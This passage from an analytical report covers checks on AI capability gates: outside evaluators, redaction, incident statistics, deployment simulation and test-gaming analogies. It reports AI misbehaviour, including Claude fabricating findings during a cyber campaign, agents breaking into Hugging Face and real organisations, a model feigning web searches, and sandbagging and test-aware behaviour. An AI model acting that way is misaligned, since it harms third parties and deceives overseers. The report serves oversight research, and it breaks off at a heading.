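Some outside evaluators have ties to the developers whose models they test. Forbes BiH's *Vojska od 15.000 hakera ovog AI startupa testira Claude, GPT-5 i Gemini* reports that OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind are among Gray Swan's customers, and that one of its founders sits on the board of the OpenAI Foundation. Gray Swan says it funds its public evaluations itself and controls the findings, and nothing in the published results shows that its business ties affected them.

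If a developer and an outside team use the same benchmark, they will tend to miss the same things, even when both are honest. Gray Swan's *The Evaluation Frontier Labs Trust Before They Ship* advertises a benchmark for hidden malicious instructions as increasingly adopted by leading developers. When both teams share a benchmark like this, a McNemar test will have few disagreements to work with, and a capture-recapture estimate will make it look as if little remains undiscovered. Gray Swan does keep its test items private, which at least makes it harder for developers to train on the answers.

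More than 100 researchers and others signed AI Evaluator Forum's *Minimum Conditions for Embedding Evaluators* (2026), an open letter about evaluators who work inside AI companies. They want these evaluators to have full editorial control and no other significant business with the developers. Gray Swan's sales would be hard to reconcile with the second condition, though the letter does not cover public trackers. The signatories also want companies to use several evaluation organisations with different expertise.

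A developer can influence the result by choosing what outsiders test. Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues (2026) write in *Frontier AI Auditing* that developers can substantially affect the timing, scope and publication of assessments that use non-public information. They recommend that auditors define their own measures instead of only checking the company's approach. If a developer asks outsiders to test only abilities it has already examined well, the two sides will agree, but their agreement will be very weak evidence that the gate is accurate.

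OpenAI's November 2026 agreements with outside evaluators are an example of limited scope. According to thezvi's *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, the company signed up Apollo Research, METR, Transluce and Goodfire, each with its own focus. Their first assessments cover alignment and safeguards during training and internal use. That may be the right priority, but these assessments will produce little evidence about whether a capability gate is accurate. They also won't allow a capture-and-recapture estimate unless the evaluators' assignments overlap.

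Apollo Research's *Principles for Embedded Evaluations* (2026) proposes that evaluators try to verify or falsify a developer's specific safety claims. The proposal concerns AI systems that covertly work against their developers, but it would also suit capability gates, where the claim to test would come from the prediction record.

### Access, redaction and publication

METR and Redwood Research, another safety organisation, carried out a pilot evaluation inside OpenAI from 21 July to 11 August 2026. The Straits Times' *External evaluators find flaws in OpenAI’s AI monitoring system in pilot review* describes the terms. Each organisation sent one researcher, who could see internal code and documentation and speak to some technical staff. The researchers used company devices that never left the premises, and OpenAI staff accompanied them on site.

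OpenAI received the full 61-page report, while the public got a broad summary from which OpenAI could redact sensitive information. The evaluators could not independently disclose what OpenAI had redacted, but they expected future evaluations to be more transparent.

Hidden redactions can change a statistical result without readers knowing. If a developer removed three of the seven abilities that only outsiders found in the earlier example, readers would see five disagreements, four of them in the outsiders' favour. The one-sided *p* would rise from 0.035 to 0.19, turning fairly strong evidence into weak evidence, even if there were a good security reason for each redaction.

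Apollo's later agreement with OpenAI partly addresses this problem. According to the terms thezvi quotes, OpenAI may request redactions of confidential information, including evidence behind a conclusion, but not just because a finding is unfavourable. Apollo can explain how the redactions affect its conclusions. It can publish information from conversations with employees only if OpenAI formally confirms that information or Apollo establishes it independently. If OpenAI declines to confirm something, Apollo can report that it declined. thezvi welcomed the arrangement but objected that it fell short of the employee-level access that Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, had promised in September.

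Developers have another reason for secrecy when evaluators work inside the company, because the evaluators could take commercial secrets to rivals, a concern The Straits Times also reports. Details of a bypass are especially sensitive until the developer has fixed the weakness. Brundage and colleagues agree that many details are legitimately confidential and take expert judgement to interpret. They also want companies to have a chance to correct factual errors before publication, without gaining undue influence over the conclusions.

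Their proposal resembles financial auditing. Auditors would see the confidential material under strict controls and publish a summary, while directors, executives and in some cases regulators would receive the full report. This would protect secrets, but the public would have to trust the auditors and whoever oversees them.

Government involvement does not guarantee publication. In October 2024, about 40 researchers found 139 new ways around the safeguards of several AI systems during a two-day exercise that the US National Institute of Standards and Technology ran with the AI safety company Humane Intelligence. According to The Decoder's *Political pressure reportedly kept a major AI vulnerability study under wraps*, the completed report was never published, reportedly because officials wanted to avoid conflict with the incoming Trump administration. If unfavourable findings are less likely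 to reach the public, the published outside tests will make gates look more accurate than they are.

Evaluators could reduce this bias without publishing dangerous or commercial details. AI Evaluator Forum wants companies to let evaluators share how their conclusions differ from those of company employees. For a paired evaluation, the most useful disclosure would be the four counts in the table, calculated before any redaction, plus the number of findings withheld.

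## Using incidents and deployment data as evidence about a gate

Outside teams test a model for a few weeks at most, while its users may work with it for months, in ways no tester has thought of. Records of that use can therefore reveal a capability that every test missed. Some describe incidents, in which a model causes harm or helps somebody cause it. Developers also hold many more records of ordinary conversations.

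A single incident can contradict a clearance. If a gate clears a model because the model could not break into a well-defended network, and the model later does so without help, the gate missed a capability. But the incident has to be well documented. An investigator must establish the model's version, safeguards and tools, how much of the work people did, and whether the result reaches the gate's threshold.

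An absence of incidents supports a clearance much less. Safeguards may be working, nobody may have tried to misuse the model, or nobody may have noticed the misuse. Suppose an evaluator thinks there is an 80% chance that a cleared model lacks the capability, in which case it will cause no incidents. If it has the capability, the evaluator expects an average of 0.5 incident reports in a year. A capable model would then have about a 61% chance (*e*^−0.5) of producing no reports, so a quiet year raises the evaluator's confidence only from 80% to about 87%. If the evaluator expected three reports from a capable model, a quiet year would raise it to about 99%.

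### Three incidents and the gates behind them

Anthropic's *Disrupting the first reported AI-orchestrated cyber espionage campaign* (2025) describes a campaign that the company detected in mid-September 2025 and attributes to a Chinese state-sponsored group it calls GTG-1002. The group used Claude Code, Anthropic's programming agent, against roughly 30 organisations, and Anthropic confirmed a handful of successful intrusions. Claude did 80 to 90% of the tactical work, mostly with standard security tools, while people chose the targets and approved the most important steps. Claude also exaggerated its findings and sometimes made them up, so the operators had to check them.

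The campaign arose in public use, so it is direct evidence of what attackers can get from a released product, but it is much less useful for checking a gate. Anthropic does not name the model version, so outsiders cannot match the campaign to a particular gate result. The group was also well resourced, and nobody knows what it would have achieved without Claude, so the campaign cannot be used to estimate uplift. The campaign also did not contradict Anthropic's tests in general. Anthropic writes in its announcement that its evaluations had already shown cyber capabilities doubling in six months, and that what stood out was how quickly attackers had used them at scale.

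The break-in at Hugging Face is easier to compare with a published rating. OpenAI's *GPT-5.6 System Card* (9 July 2026) rated GPT-5.6 Sol as High but not Critical for cybersecurity. A Critical model can find and exploit new flaws in many hardened systems without human help, or can devise and carry out new kinds of attack on hardened targets from only a general goal. OpenAI had run Sol for days at a time against widely used software, including web browsers, and Sol found promising flaws but never produced a complete working exploit. The UK AI Security Institute found that Sol finished a 32-step attack on a simulated company network in 7 of 10 attempts, but noted that the network was simpler than real ones.

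Between 11 and 13 July, AI agents compromised parts of Hugging Face's production systems during OpenAI's internal cyber tests. OpenAI's technical report on the break-in concludes that autonomous agents can "successfully attack hardened production environments". OpenAI had just written that Sol could not do something very similar. However, Sol played a minor part in the break-in. According to OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), the main driver was an internal research model comparable in scale to Sol. Agents running on Sol gained some access, and one repeated a technique that other agents had already worked out, but its attempts to go further failed.

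OpenAI's ratings of the GPT-5.6 family do not cover the research model, whose cyber capabilities the company was still measuring at the time. The incident is therefore strong evidence about the research model, but only a reason to re-examine Sol's rating, for example by testing Sol within a group of cooperating agents. The definition of Critical is also unclear about how well defended a "hardened" target must be. OpenAI did not raise the rating afterwards, and still treats a new version of Sol as High in its *GPT-5.6 August Updates*. When it introduced Sol, OpenAI had warned that benchmark thresholds cannot capture every way people might use a model or combine it with other tools.

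OpenAI's disclosure led Anthropic to search 141,006 of its own cyber test runs. Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) reports that Claude models gained unauthorised access to the systems of three real organisations in six of those runs. Because of a misunderstanding with an outside testing partner, the test machines had internet access, although Claude was told in the prompt that they did not. The models were Claude Opus 4.7, Claude Mythos 5 and an internal research model, all without the classifiers that screen the released versions.

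The models used basic techniques and exploited no complex flaws, so the incidents demonstrate a fairly modest capability, even though the systems were real. The incidents also could not contradict a cyber clearance from Anthropic, because its policy at the time had no threshold for hacking. Anthropic regards them as closer to an operational failure than an alignment failure.

### Why a rise in reports may not be decay

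The number of reports that an incident database receives depends on four things:

expected reports = exposure × true rate × chance of detection × chance of reporting

Exposure is the amount of use, such as the number of sessions. The true rate is the number of incidents per session. The chance of detection is the probability that somebody recognises an incident, and the chance of reporting is the probability that a recognised incident reaches the database. The figures below are invented.

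| Situation | Sessions (millions) | Incidents per million | Detected | Reported | Expected reports |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| First year | 100 | 0.4 | 20% | 25% | 2 |
| Use doubles | 200 | 0.4 | 20% | 25% | 4 |
| Monitoring improves | 100 | 0.4 | 40% | 25% | 4 |
| Reporting becomes compulsory | 100 | 0.4 | 20% | 100% | 8 |
| True rate quadruples | 100 | 1.6 | 20% | 25% | 8 |

A reporting duty that everyone obeys adds as many reports as a fourfold rise in the true rate, so someone who sees only the totals cannot tell which has happened. The totals are also noisy. If two years had 10 reports between them and nothing had changed from one year to the next, 8 or more of the reports would still fall in the second year about 5% of the time.

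Even a rise in the true rate may not mean that the gate has decayed. The rate would also rise if more people tried to misuse the model, or if they found a way around its safeguards, even if the gate's errors stayed the same.

Incident counts depend on whether anyone looks for incidents. Anthropic found its incidents in a search that followed OpenAI's disclosure, and without that search they might never have been counted. The two affected organisations that Anthropic reached had not noticed anything. A monthly count of disclosures would show a cluster in July 2026, although the earliest of Anthropic's incidents dates from April.

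An automatic alert counts as detection only if someone understands what it means. OpenAI's monitoring flagged unusual activity in its research systems on 27 June. Staff traced it to a cyber evaluation but advised that the evaluation could continue. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) reports that the company missed and failed to act on several warning signs. The account of those early signs comes mainly from OpenAI. Fortune's *OpenAI publishes technical report on how its agents hacked Hugging Face* (2026) reports that OpenAI asked METR and Redwood Research to examine only the events of 7 to 13 July.

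Large and persistent incidents are probably also easier to detect than small ones. Anthropic noticed GTG-1002 because the attack went on for so long. An incident database will therefore tend to contain more conspicuous misuse and may omit quieter groups.

Developers can remove some of these distortions by running each improved monitor on old logs too, so that the same method covers the whole period. Anthropic's search also reports how many runs it covered, which most incident reports omit. Four of the six runs reached the same organisation during the same test, so counting three events is safer. That gives a rate of about 2 per 100,000 runs, with a 95% interval from 0.4 to 6. A database of outside reports could mark and separately count those that someone would have submitted under the old rules.

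### What zero reports can rule out

If reports arrive independently and the expected number is λ, the chance of receiving none is *e*^−λ, which is about 5% when λ is 3. An evaluator who has received no reports can therefore set a 95% upper bound of about 3 on the expected number, a result known as the rule of three.

This bound applies to incidents that someone detects and reports. To get a bound on all incidents, the evaluator must divide it by the chance that an incident becomes a report:

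| Share of incidents detected and reported | Upper bound on true incidents |
|---|---|
| 100% | 3 |
| 50% | 6 |
| 10% | 30 |
| 1% | 300 |

If one in ten incidents is reported, a year without reports is compatible with about 30 incidents. That might be reassuring for a gate that covers minor fraud, but it clearly isn't for one that covers biological weapons.

The share is usually a guess. Neither of the two organisations that Anthropic reached had noticed the intrusion, but with only two cases, the chance of detection could still be as high as about 78%. A developer could get a better estimate by staging harmless imitations of misuse and counting how many its monitors catch. If they caught 12 of 40 and the developer reported everything it detected, the bound would be about 10 true incidents. Real attackers may be harder to catch than the imitations, which would make the estimated share too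 high.

### Correcting for late reports

Recent months nearly always look safer than they were, because some of their incidents have not yet come to light. The delays in the three cases varied a great deal:

| | When it happened | When the developer recognised it | When it became public |
|---|---|---|---|
| GTG-1002 campaign | By mid-September 2025 | Mid-September 2025 | 13 November 2025 |
| Hugging Face break-in | 11 to 13 July 2026 | 20 July | 16 July, from Hugging Face; 21 July, from OpenAI |
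| Anthropic's test runs | From April 2026 | 24 July | 30 July |

Databases can add a further delay. OECD's *Anthropic AI Models Breach Security During Testing, Prompting Safety Overhaul* (2026), an entry in an international incident monitor, is dated 1 September. A researcher who sorted incidents by entry date would place its April events almost five months too late. Databases should therefore record separate dates for the event, its detection and its publication.

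With those dates, researchers can estimate how many reports are still to come. They work out from older incidents what share of reports normally arrives within one month, two months and so on, and divide each recent count by that share. Epidemiologists use the same method, called nowcasting, to estimate recent cases of a disease. In this invented example, the researcher makes the calculation at the end of September:

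| Month of the incident | Reports so far | Share that normally arrives by now | Corrected count |
|---|---|---|---|
| June | 6 | 95% | 6.3 |
| July | 5 | 80% | 6.3 |
| August | 3 | 50% | 6.0 |
| September | 1 | 20% | 5.0 |

Incidents seem to be dying out in the raw counts, but the corrected counts are nearly flat. The latest corrected count, for September, is very uncertain. A single report is compatible with an expected number from nearly 0 to 5.6, so the corrected count could be anything up to about 28. If September had no reports, the corrected count would be zero, which would be misleading. It would be better to use the rule of three, which gives an upper bound of 15 eventual reports (3 divided by 0.2).

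The method also assumes that delays stay the same. Suppose a new law makes developers report faster, so that 60% of reports arrive in the first month instead of 20%. Three reports in the first month then imply a total of 5, but a researcher still using the old share would estimate 15 and might mistake the difference for decay. Researchers make the opposite error when they estimate delays from recent incidents, because the slowest reports about those incidents are still missing. Delays then look shorter than they are, and the correction is too small.

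### What reporting laws can supply

New legal duties should increase the number of incident reports, but most of these duties depend on harm, which is only loosely related to capability. The European Union's AI Act, adopted in 2024, requires developers of general-purpose models with systemic risk to report serious incidents to the European Commission's AI Office without undue delay. It defines these incidents mainly by their consequences, such as death, serious damage to health or property, or serious disruption of critical infrastructure.

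California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, which took effect in January 2026, gives developers 15 days to report a "critical safety incident" to the state's Office of Emergency Services. Most categories of incident require death, injury or a catastrophe. One category is closer to what a capability gate measures. It covers a model that deceives its developer to escape controls or monitoring in a way that demonstrates greater catastrophic risk, but excludes behaviour during tests designed to bring out such deception. New York's RAISE Act sets a limit of 72 hours, but its duties begin in January 2027, so it provides no data for 2026.

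A model can demonstrate a dangerous capability without hurting anyone, and many such events will fall outside these definitions. The California office is due to publish anonymous, aggregated summaries from 2027. Those could show whether reports are becoming more common, but checking a particular clearance would require knowing which model was involved and how much people had used it. The individual reports that regulators receive could be far more useful, especially if regulators also asked for the model version, the safeguards, how the developer discovered the incident and the three dates.

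Better incident counts would fill a gap. The *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) describes AI-assisted scams, fraud and blackmail as well documented, but finds only limited systematic data on how common and severe they are. However, the first years of any new reporting duty will be a poor time to look for decay in a gate, because reporting itself will be changing.

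### Forecasting behaviour before release

Ordinary conversations avoid several of these problems. The developer knows how many there are, can sample them at random, and does not have to wait for a victim to complain. *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment* (Williams, Sheahan and colleagues, 2026) describes how OpenAI used such conversations to forecast what its models would do after release.

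The researchers took a random sample of recent ChatGPT conversations with an older model, after removing identifying details. They cut each conversation off after one of the user's messages and had the new model write the next reply. Another model then labelled the replies for 20 kinds of misbehaviour, such as hateful content or deceiving the user about the use of a tool. The share of replies with each label was the forecast. After release, they labelled real conversations with the new model in the same way and compared the rates.

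The study covers four releases of GPT-5 models between August 2025 and March 2026, and about 1.3 million conversations. Across 60 comparisons, forecasts were generally within a factor of two to five of the real rates, and the correlation on a logarithmic scale was 0.91. That correlation is less impressive than it sounds, because some kinds of misbehaviour are always much more common than others, so even a forecast of no change could produce a high correlation.

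Williams and colleagues therefore compared their simulation method with two simpler ones. The "challenging prompts" baseline uses real prompts that had previously led models to misbehave. The other baseline assumes that each rate will stay as it was for the previous model. On categories that both simulation and challenging prompts covered, and whose real rate changed by a factor of at least 1.5, simulation predicted the direction of the change correctly in 12 of 13 cases, compared with 7 of 13 for challenging prompts.

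Simulation did not beat this second baseline overall. For GPT-5.4, it came closer in 11 of 20 categories, but its average score was no better (*p* = 0.66). It did better in 8 of the 11 categories that changed by a factor of at least 1.5, but in only 3 of the 9 that changed less. This is still useful because developers most need a forecast when behaviour changes, although they do not know in advance which categories will change.

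The researchers preregistered their hypotheses and scoring rules. They improved the simulation after GPT-5.4's release, but filed the revised forecasts before looking at the outcomes. They later found two errors, and correcting either one made the comparison less favourable to their method. One error was that someone had entered the previous rate of fabricated facts as 74 per 100,000 replies instead of 267.7. After correction, the method's advantage over the challenging prompts had a *p* of 0.047, but they write that this should not count as confirmation because they made the corrections after seeing the results. Readers can judge how much the corrections mattered because the original version was registered.

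The largest error was for "calculator hacking", in which a model uses its web browser as a calculator while behaving as if it had searched for something. Simulation predicted 1.7 cases per 100,000 replies from GPT-5.4, but the real rate was 35.2, 21 times as high. To find the cause, Williams and colleagues also ran GPT-5.4 on conversations from its own deployment. Because the model and the kind of conversation were now the same, any remaining difference from the real rate had to come from the simulated environment. Most of the largest errors came from the environment. With a perfect simulated environment, the largest remaining error would have been a factor of about 2.5.

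Rates can also change without a new model. In the typical category, misbehaviour varied more from week to week within one release than between neighbouring releases, perhaps partly because OpenAI changed the instructions that accompany the model. An evaluator who compares one week before a release with one week after could easily mistake this variation for an effect of the new model.

#### Rare events and shared errors

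Simulation provides little evidence about very rare events. If a failure occurs once in 10 million conversations, a sample of 1 million has only about a 10% chance of containing it. The researchers assumed that the audit for new kinds of misbehaviour would detect any new kind that appeared at least ten times among about 700,000 replies, which let them rule out new kinds with a rate of about 0.003% or more. If a single case had been enough, the rule of three would have given a limit almost seven times lower.

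The same model also labelled the forecasts and the outcomes, so both rates exclude any deception it consistently misses. Old conversations may not reveal what a new model does with tools its predecessor lacked.

OpenAI ran the study on its own data, but outsiders can use a weaker version of the method. Forecasts based on WildChat, a public collection of conversations from 2023 and 2024, were off by an average factor of 2.44, compared with 1.75 for recent private data. Forecasts from the public data also correctly identified which of two models would behave better about 64% of the time. An outside team could produce rough forecasts without access to the developer's logs, but it would need the developer's data to check them.

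Forecasts are useful for monitoring only if the method stays fixed long enough for someone to check them. In its system card for GPT-5.6, OpenAI published new forecasts for Sol but wrote that it could not fairly validate its earlier ones for GPT-5.5, because it had since changed the simulation too much. It could have avoided this by running the old version of the simulation alongside the new one.

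#### Adapting the design to capability gates

The study measures what models do in ordinary use. It doesn't show whether a capability gate is accurate, because a model may have a dangerous skill that no user ever asks for. But a developer could use the same design for a capability that people use often. Before release, the developer would predict what share of tasks of a given difficulty the new model will complete and fix the scoring method, then compare the prediction with real use. If the predictions fell further below the real rates with each release, the gate's tests would probably be becoming a less accurate measure of what the models can do.

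Automated AI research is the most promising candidate, because a developer's own engineers give models such tasks every day and misuse safeguards should rarely interfere. Simulating this work is harder than simulating a chat, since the model reads and changes files and uses other software. Williams and colleagues tried simulating about 120,000 internal programming sessions at OpenAI, using another model to imitate the software's responses. When they gave that model the original session, the matching code and records of past responses, among other aids, a separate model mistook the simulated session for the real one 49.5% of the time, close to the 50% expected for a perfect imitation.

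The design would work poorly for biological weapons. Few users attempt anything relevant, and safeguards should stop most who do, so the rate in real use would mainly measure how many users try and how well the safeguards work.

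## Telling decay apart from other causes of disagreement

If outside teams contradict more of a gate's clearances each year, the gate may have decayed, or capable models may have become more common among those tested.

Take a gate with a sensitivity of 80% and a specificity of 90%. If 10 of 100 tested models are capable, the gate misses 2 of them and correctly clears 81 of the other 90. Two of its 83 clearances are then wrong, or 2.4%. If 50 of the 100 are capable, it misses 10 and correctly clears 45, so 10 of 55 clearances are wrong, or 18%. The gate has not changed. With *π* as the share of tested models that are capable, the general formula is

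share of clearances that are wrong = (1 − sensitivity) × *π* / [(1 − sensitivity) × *π* + specificity × (1 − *π*)]

The share of flags that are wrong falls when capable models become more common, in this example from 9 of 17 (53%) to 5 of 45 (11%), but rises when the gate's sensitivity falls. Lower sensitivity also raises the share of clearances that are wrong, but only up to a limit. With only 10 capable models, a gate that missed all of them would have 10 wrong clearances in 91 (11%), so a share of 18% would need another explanation.

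Evaluators will rarely be able to use this contrast directly, because wrong flags are so hard to prove. A more practical method is to take only the models that independent evidence has shown to be capable and calculate what share of them the gate flagged each year. These models should also be about equally far above the threshold.

### Comparing the gate with an audit test over time

An audit test measures the same capability as the gate, but no decision depends on it. If developers' behaviour has changed the gate's scores, results on the two tests should start to improve at different rates. Economists call this method difference in differences, and use it to estimate the effect of a law by comparing places that adopted it with places that did not.

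The invented figures below are points gained per model generation.

| | Before adoption | After adoption | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gate test | 9 | 4 | −5 |
| Audit test | 10 | 12 | +2 |
| Gate minus audit | −1 | −8 | −7 |

The audit test shows that AI progress sped up by 2 points per generation, although the gate's scores alone might suggest that it slowed. If the gate had tracked the speedup, its scores would have risen by 11 points per generation instead of 4, so the estimated shift is −7 points per generation. After three generations the gate would read 21 points too low, which could easily keep a capable model below the threshold. A positive shift would mean that the gate's scores had become inflated, and models would be flagged wrongly.

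The estimate combines four averages, so its error includes the error in each of them. If every average has a standard error of 1.5 points, the shift has a standard error of 3 points, and its 95% interval runs from about −13 to −1. If every average had a standard error of 2 points, the interval would include zero.

#### The assumption of parallel trends

The calculation assumes that, if nobody had adopted the gate, the difference between the two tests' gains would have stayed the same (−1 point in the example). The tests don't need equal scores or equal gains.

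Nobody can observe what would have happened without the gate, but evaluators can check whether the difference between the gate's gain and the audit's gain was stable before adoption. If the gate's gain minus the audit's was −1, −2 and 0 in three earlier generations, it looks reasonable to assume that the difference would have stayed stable without the gate. If it was +3, −1 and −5, the average is still −1, but the difference was already falling by 4 points per generation. On that trend, the next value would have been about −9 even without the gate.

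Evaluators can also repeat the calculation with a false adoption date, one or two generations before the real one, or with a pair of tests for a capability that no gate covers. Neither should show a shift. A shift in either would suggest that the comparison is flawed, but finding none doesn't prove that it is sound, because with only three earlier generations a large difference in trends could go unnoticed.

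Several ordinary events would break the assumption. When scores on a test are near the maximum, they have little room to rise. Ulurmak and Kurban note that scores can also bunch together well below the maximum, and report high saturation in 54.5% of benchmarks more than five years old, compared with 42.9% of those less than two years old. If the gate's test is older than the audit test, progress on it may slow first. New software might help models with one test and not the other. Developers may also start to care about the audit test, perhaps because customers read its results, and then its scores no longer show how models perform without pressure on developers to raise them.

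Anything that affects both tests equally cancels out of the calculation. This is useful when the common factor is general progress, but a model that deliberately does badly on every test will also produce no shift.

### School tests and car emissions

Governments had this problem with other measurements long before anyone tested AI models. In the early 1990s, Kentucky introduced a school test, KIRIS, and began to reward or sanction schools based on the results. Kentucky pupils also took the National Assessment of Educational Progress (NAEP), a federal test with no consequences for schools. *The Validity of Gains in Scores on the Kentucky Instructional Results Information System* (Koretz and Barron, RAND, 1998) compared the two.

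| Kentucky pupils | Gain on KIRIS | Gain on NAEP |
|---|---|---|
| Reading, fourth grade, 1992 to 1994 | about 0.75 | about 0 |
| Mathematics, fourth grade, 1992 to 1996 | 0.61 | 0.17 |
| Mathematics, eighth grade, 1992 to 1996 | 0.52 | 0.13 |

The gains are in standard deviations so that the two tests can be compared. Pupils did get better at mathematics, but the gains on KIRIS were about four times as large as those on NAEP. The test and its consequences were introduced almost together, so there was no earlier period to compare with. The result therefore depends on a stronger assumption than difference in differences requires, which is that both tests would have risen equally without the rewards. Kentucky had modelled KIRIS partly on NAEP, which makes it less likely that the assumption failed because teachers taught more of what only KIRIS covered.

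Klein, Hamilton and colleagues (2000), also at RAND, found much the same in *What Do Test Scores in Texas Tell Us?* Texas pupils gained several times as much on the state's own test, TAAS, as on NAEP. The researchers also gave other tests to pupils in 20 Texas schools. On those tests, schools with more poor pupils had lower scores, as they usually do, but on TAAS this relationship almost disappeared. So besides rising, TAAS scores had lost their normal connection with other facts about the schools.

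Carmakers, like AI developers, have reason to want a low test result. European rules limit the average carbon dioxide emissions of a manufacturer's new cars, as measured in a laboratory. The 2018 update of *From Laboratory to Road*, by Tietge, Díaz and colleagues at the International Council on Clean Transportation (ICCT), compares the official figures with the fuel that about 1.3 million cars used in practice. Real emissions were about 8% above the official figures for new cars in 2001, and 39% above them in 2017. Official average emissions fell from about 170 to 119 grams per kilometre over that period, or 30%. Adjusted for the gap, they fell from about 184 to 165, or only 10%.

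Some of these records came from people who log their fuel use on a website and others from companies that manage fleets of cars, so the drivers were not a random sample. This would distort the size of the gap in any one year, but it cannot easily explain a rise of 31 percentage points unless the drivers changed a great deal. The ICCT attributes most of the rise to manufacturers making fuller use of tolerances in the test procedure, which they could do legally.

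In 2014, researchers at West Virginia University, working for the ICCT, reported on three diesel cars they had driven on American roads with portable measuring equipment. One Volkswagen emitted 15 to 35 times the permitted amount of nitrogen oxides and another emitted 5 to 20 times, though both had met the standard in the laboratory. Volkswagen admitted in September 2015 that its software made the cars clean their exhaust properly only when it detected the official test.

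In all these cases, somebody had a second measurement that nobody was rewarded for doing well on. To detect the slow changes, that measurement also had to be made the same way for many years. Detection still took a long time. Koretz and Barron published six years after the first KIRIS results, the first *Laboratory to Road* report came out in 2013, and Volkswagen had been selling the cars for about six years before the problem was detected. A gate could be used on a dozen generations of AI models in that time.

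Unlike education researchers, who can't give a new test to the fourth-graders of 1992, AI evaluators can construct the missing baseline afterwards. If developers keep a model from before the gate's adoption, evaluators can run a new audit test on it.

### New questions, odd scores and results near the threshold

A comparison over several generations shows that the gate and the audit test no longer agree, but not why. Some quicker checks give more direct evidence of the cause.

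#### Secret and newly written items

If a model has learned the gate's questions, it should do worse on new questions of the same kind. *The Effects of High-Stakes Testing on Achievement* (Koretz, Linn and colleagues, 1991) describes a school district that replaced its third-grade mathematics test. Scores fell by about half a school year, then recovered over the next few years as teachers got used to the new test. When the researchers gave the old test to a sample of pupils, those pupils scored about half a year lower than earlier pupils had when the test still counted. Pupils had evidently become better at whichever test was in use without improving as much in mathematics.

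Suppose a model answers 70 of 100 old items correctly, but only 55 of 100 new ones. The 15-point difference has a standard error of about 7 points, so chance alone is unlikely to explain it. But the new items may be harder. To check, evaluators can give both sets to an archived model whose training ended before the old items became public. If that model does equally well on both, leaked answers or practice on similar questions is the more likely cause.

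If the model scores worse on the old questions than on the new ones, that would suggest the developer has trained it to refuse the old ones. Similar scores are hard to interpret, because a model that refuses or underperforms on everything in the subject will do equally badly on both sets. When evaluators run new questions through a developer's own service, the developer may be able to read them, so a careful evaluator would keep some questions for a single use.

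#### Scores below what general capability predicts

Abilities tend to rise together, so a model's results in mathematics, programming and general knowledge roughly predict its gate score. The residual is the actual score minus the predicted score. If earlier models usually scored within 5 points of their predictions, and a new model scores 45 against a prediction of 60, its residual of −15 should be investigated.

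A low score may be correct because the developer removed dangerous biology from the training data. The model may also have refused many questions or underperformed. Fine-tuning it on a small amount of relevant material helps separate these explanations, since a model that quickly reaches the predicted score probably had the knowledge already. Counting refusals also helps and takes less work.

thezvi reports a mild example. OpenAI's biology tests for its High threshold showed a slight decline for GPT-6.2 Astra, although the company calls it one of its two most capable released models for cybersecurity. The tests for the stricter Critical threshold showed small net progress. He worried about sandbagging, but more because sandbagging worries him in general than because of these scores. Small changes in opposite directions are weak evidence that the model was holding back.

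The prediction can also be wrong. If developers train heavily for well-known general benchmarks, those scores will rise faster than real ability. Every new model will then score lower on the gate than predicted, even if the gate is accurate.

#### Results just below the threshold

If developers adjust a model or its test until the model passes, an unusual number of results should fall just below the threshold. Suppose 30 results lie within 5 points of the threshold, with 22 below it and 8 above. If each result were equally likely to fall on either side, the chance of 22 or more falling below would be under 1%.

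However, results near a threshold are often not equally likely to fall above or below it. When models are only beginning to approach the threshold, most results near it will be below it for a while. If the gate results bunch up near the threshold but the same models' audit scores are spread evenly, somebody or something probably acted on the gate's scores. This might be harmless too, for example if the developer stopped training early to keep the model below the threshold, but then the audit scores should be lower as well.

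Detecting bunching just below a threshold takes far more results than most gates have. If six results were near the threshold and each was equally likely to fall on either side, at least five would fall below it about 11% of the time. Detecting bunching also requires a numerical threshold, which developers often don't publish. A record of every test run could be more informative, because it would show whether the developer kept repeating a test until the model passed.

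### When models recognise the test

AI models increasingly recognise when they are being tested, which is called evaluation awareness. Nobody has to intend this, whereas Volkswagen's engineers had to write software that recognised the test. O'Brien's *Evaluation Awareness* distinguishes two strategic responses: sandbagging, which would directly make a capability gate miss a capability, and appearing more cooperative than the model is.

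Measurements of evaluation awareness vary widely between models and scenarios. The forum overview *where we are on evaluation awareness* reports that Claude Sonnet 4.5 mentioned being tested in 10 to 15% of behavioural audits, compared with 1 to 3% for earlier models. *Chinese AI models are learning to detect safety tests* (Constantin, 2026) reports a score of 60% for Kimi K2.6 in tests by Neo Research, a safety laboratory in Singapore. *Like US models, Chinese AI is learning to ‘game’ safety tests* (Chow, 2026) reports that Chinese models went from almost no awareness to near the level of American ones within months. These percentages come from different tests and should not be compared with each other, but both comparisons over time show awareness increasing.

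#### A gap in an unexpected direction

The most useful measurement for this purpose compares tests with real use. In *Eval-production behavior gaps in agent safety and the role of eval-awareness*, Hsu and Arnesen (2026) measured how often six models at OpenAI responded properly to warnings and restrictions during long tasks, both in a test and in comparable cases from real use. All six did worse in the test, although one might expect models to behave better when they know that someone is watching.

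Infobae's *OpenAI admitió que sus modelos de IA detectan cuándo los evalúan* (2026) reports that the gaps ranged from 10.2 to 37.4 percentage points. Depending on the model, the written reasoning mentioned a test in 57.0 to 83.7% of test runs and 4.6 to 23.5% of real cases.

The models' guesses about the purpose of the test seem to have mattered more than their awareness of it:

| What the model thought the test measured | Success in the test |
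|---|---|
| Whether it respects warnings (correct) | 61.3% |
| Whether it resists malicious instructions hidden in its materials (wrong) | 22.8% |
| All attempts | 46.1% |

These percentages alone could mislead, because a model that understands a situation well may both guess the purpose and act correctly. Hsu and Arnesen therefore varied what they told the models. Saying that it was a test made no significant difference. Stating the correct purpose raised success substantially, and stating a wrong one lowered it, so the model's belief about the purpose did affect its behaviour.

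The size of the gap is less certain than its cause. Infobae notes that the test cases were only approximately matched to real cases, and that there were only six models. Some of the gap may therefore have causes other than awareness. *A Framework for Eval Awareness* points out that a model may believe a test is real and still behave differently after release, because the test did not represent the real job accurately.

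#### What this means for a capability gate

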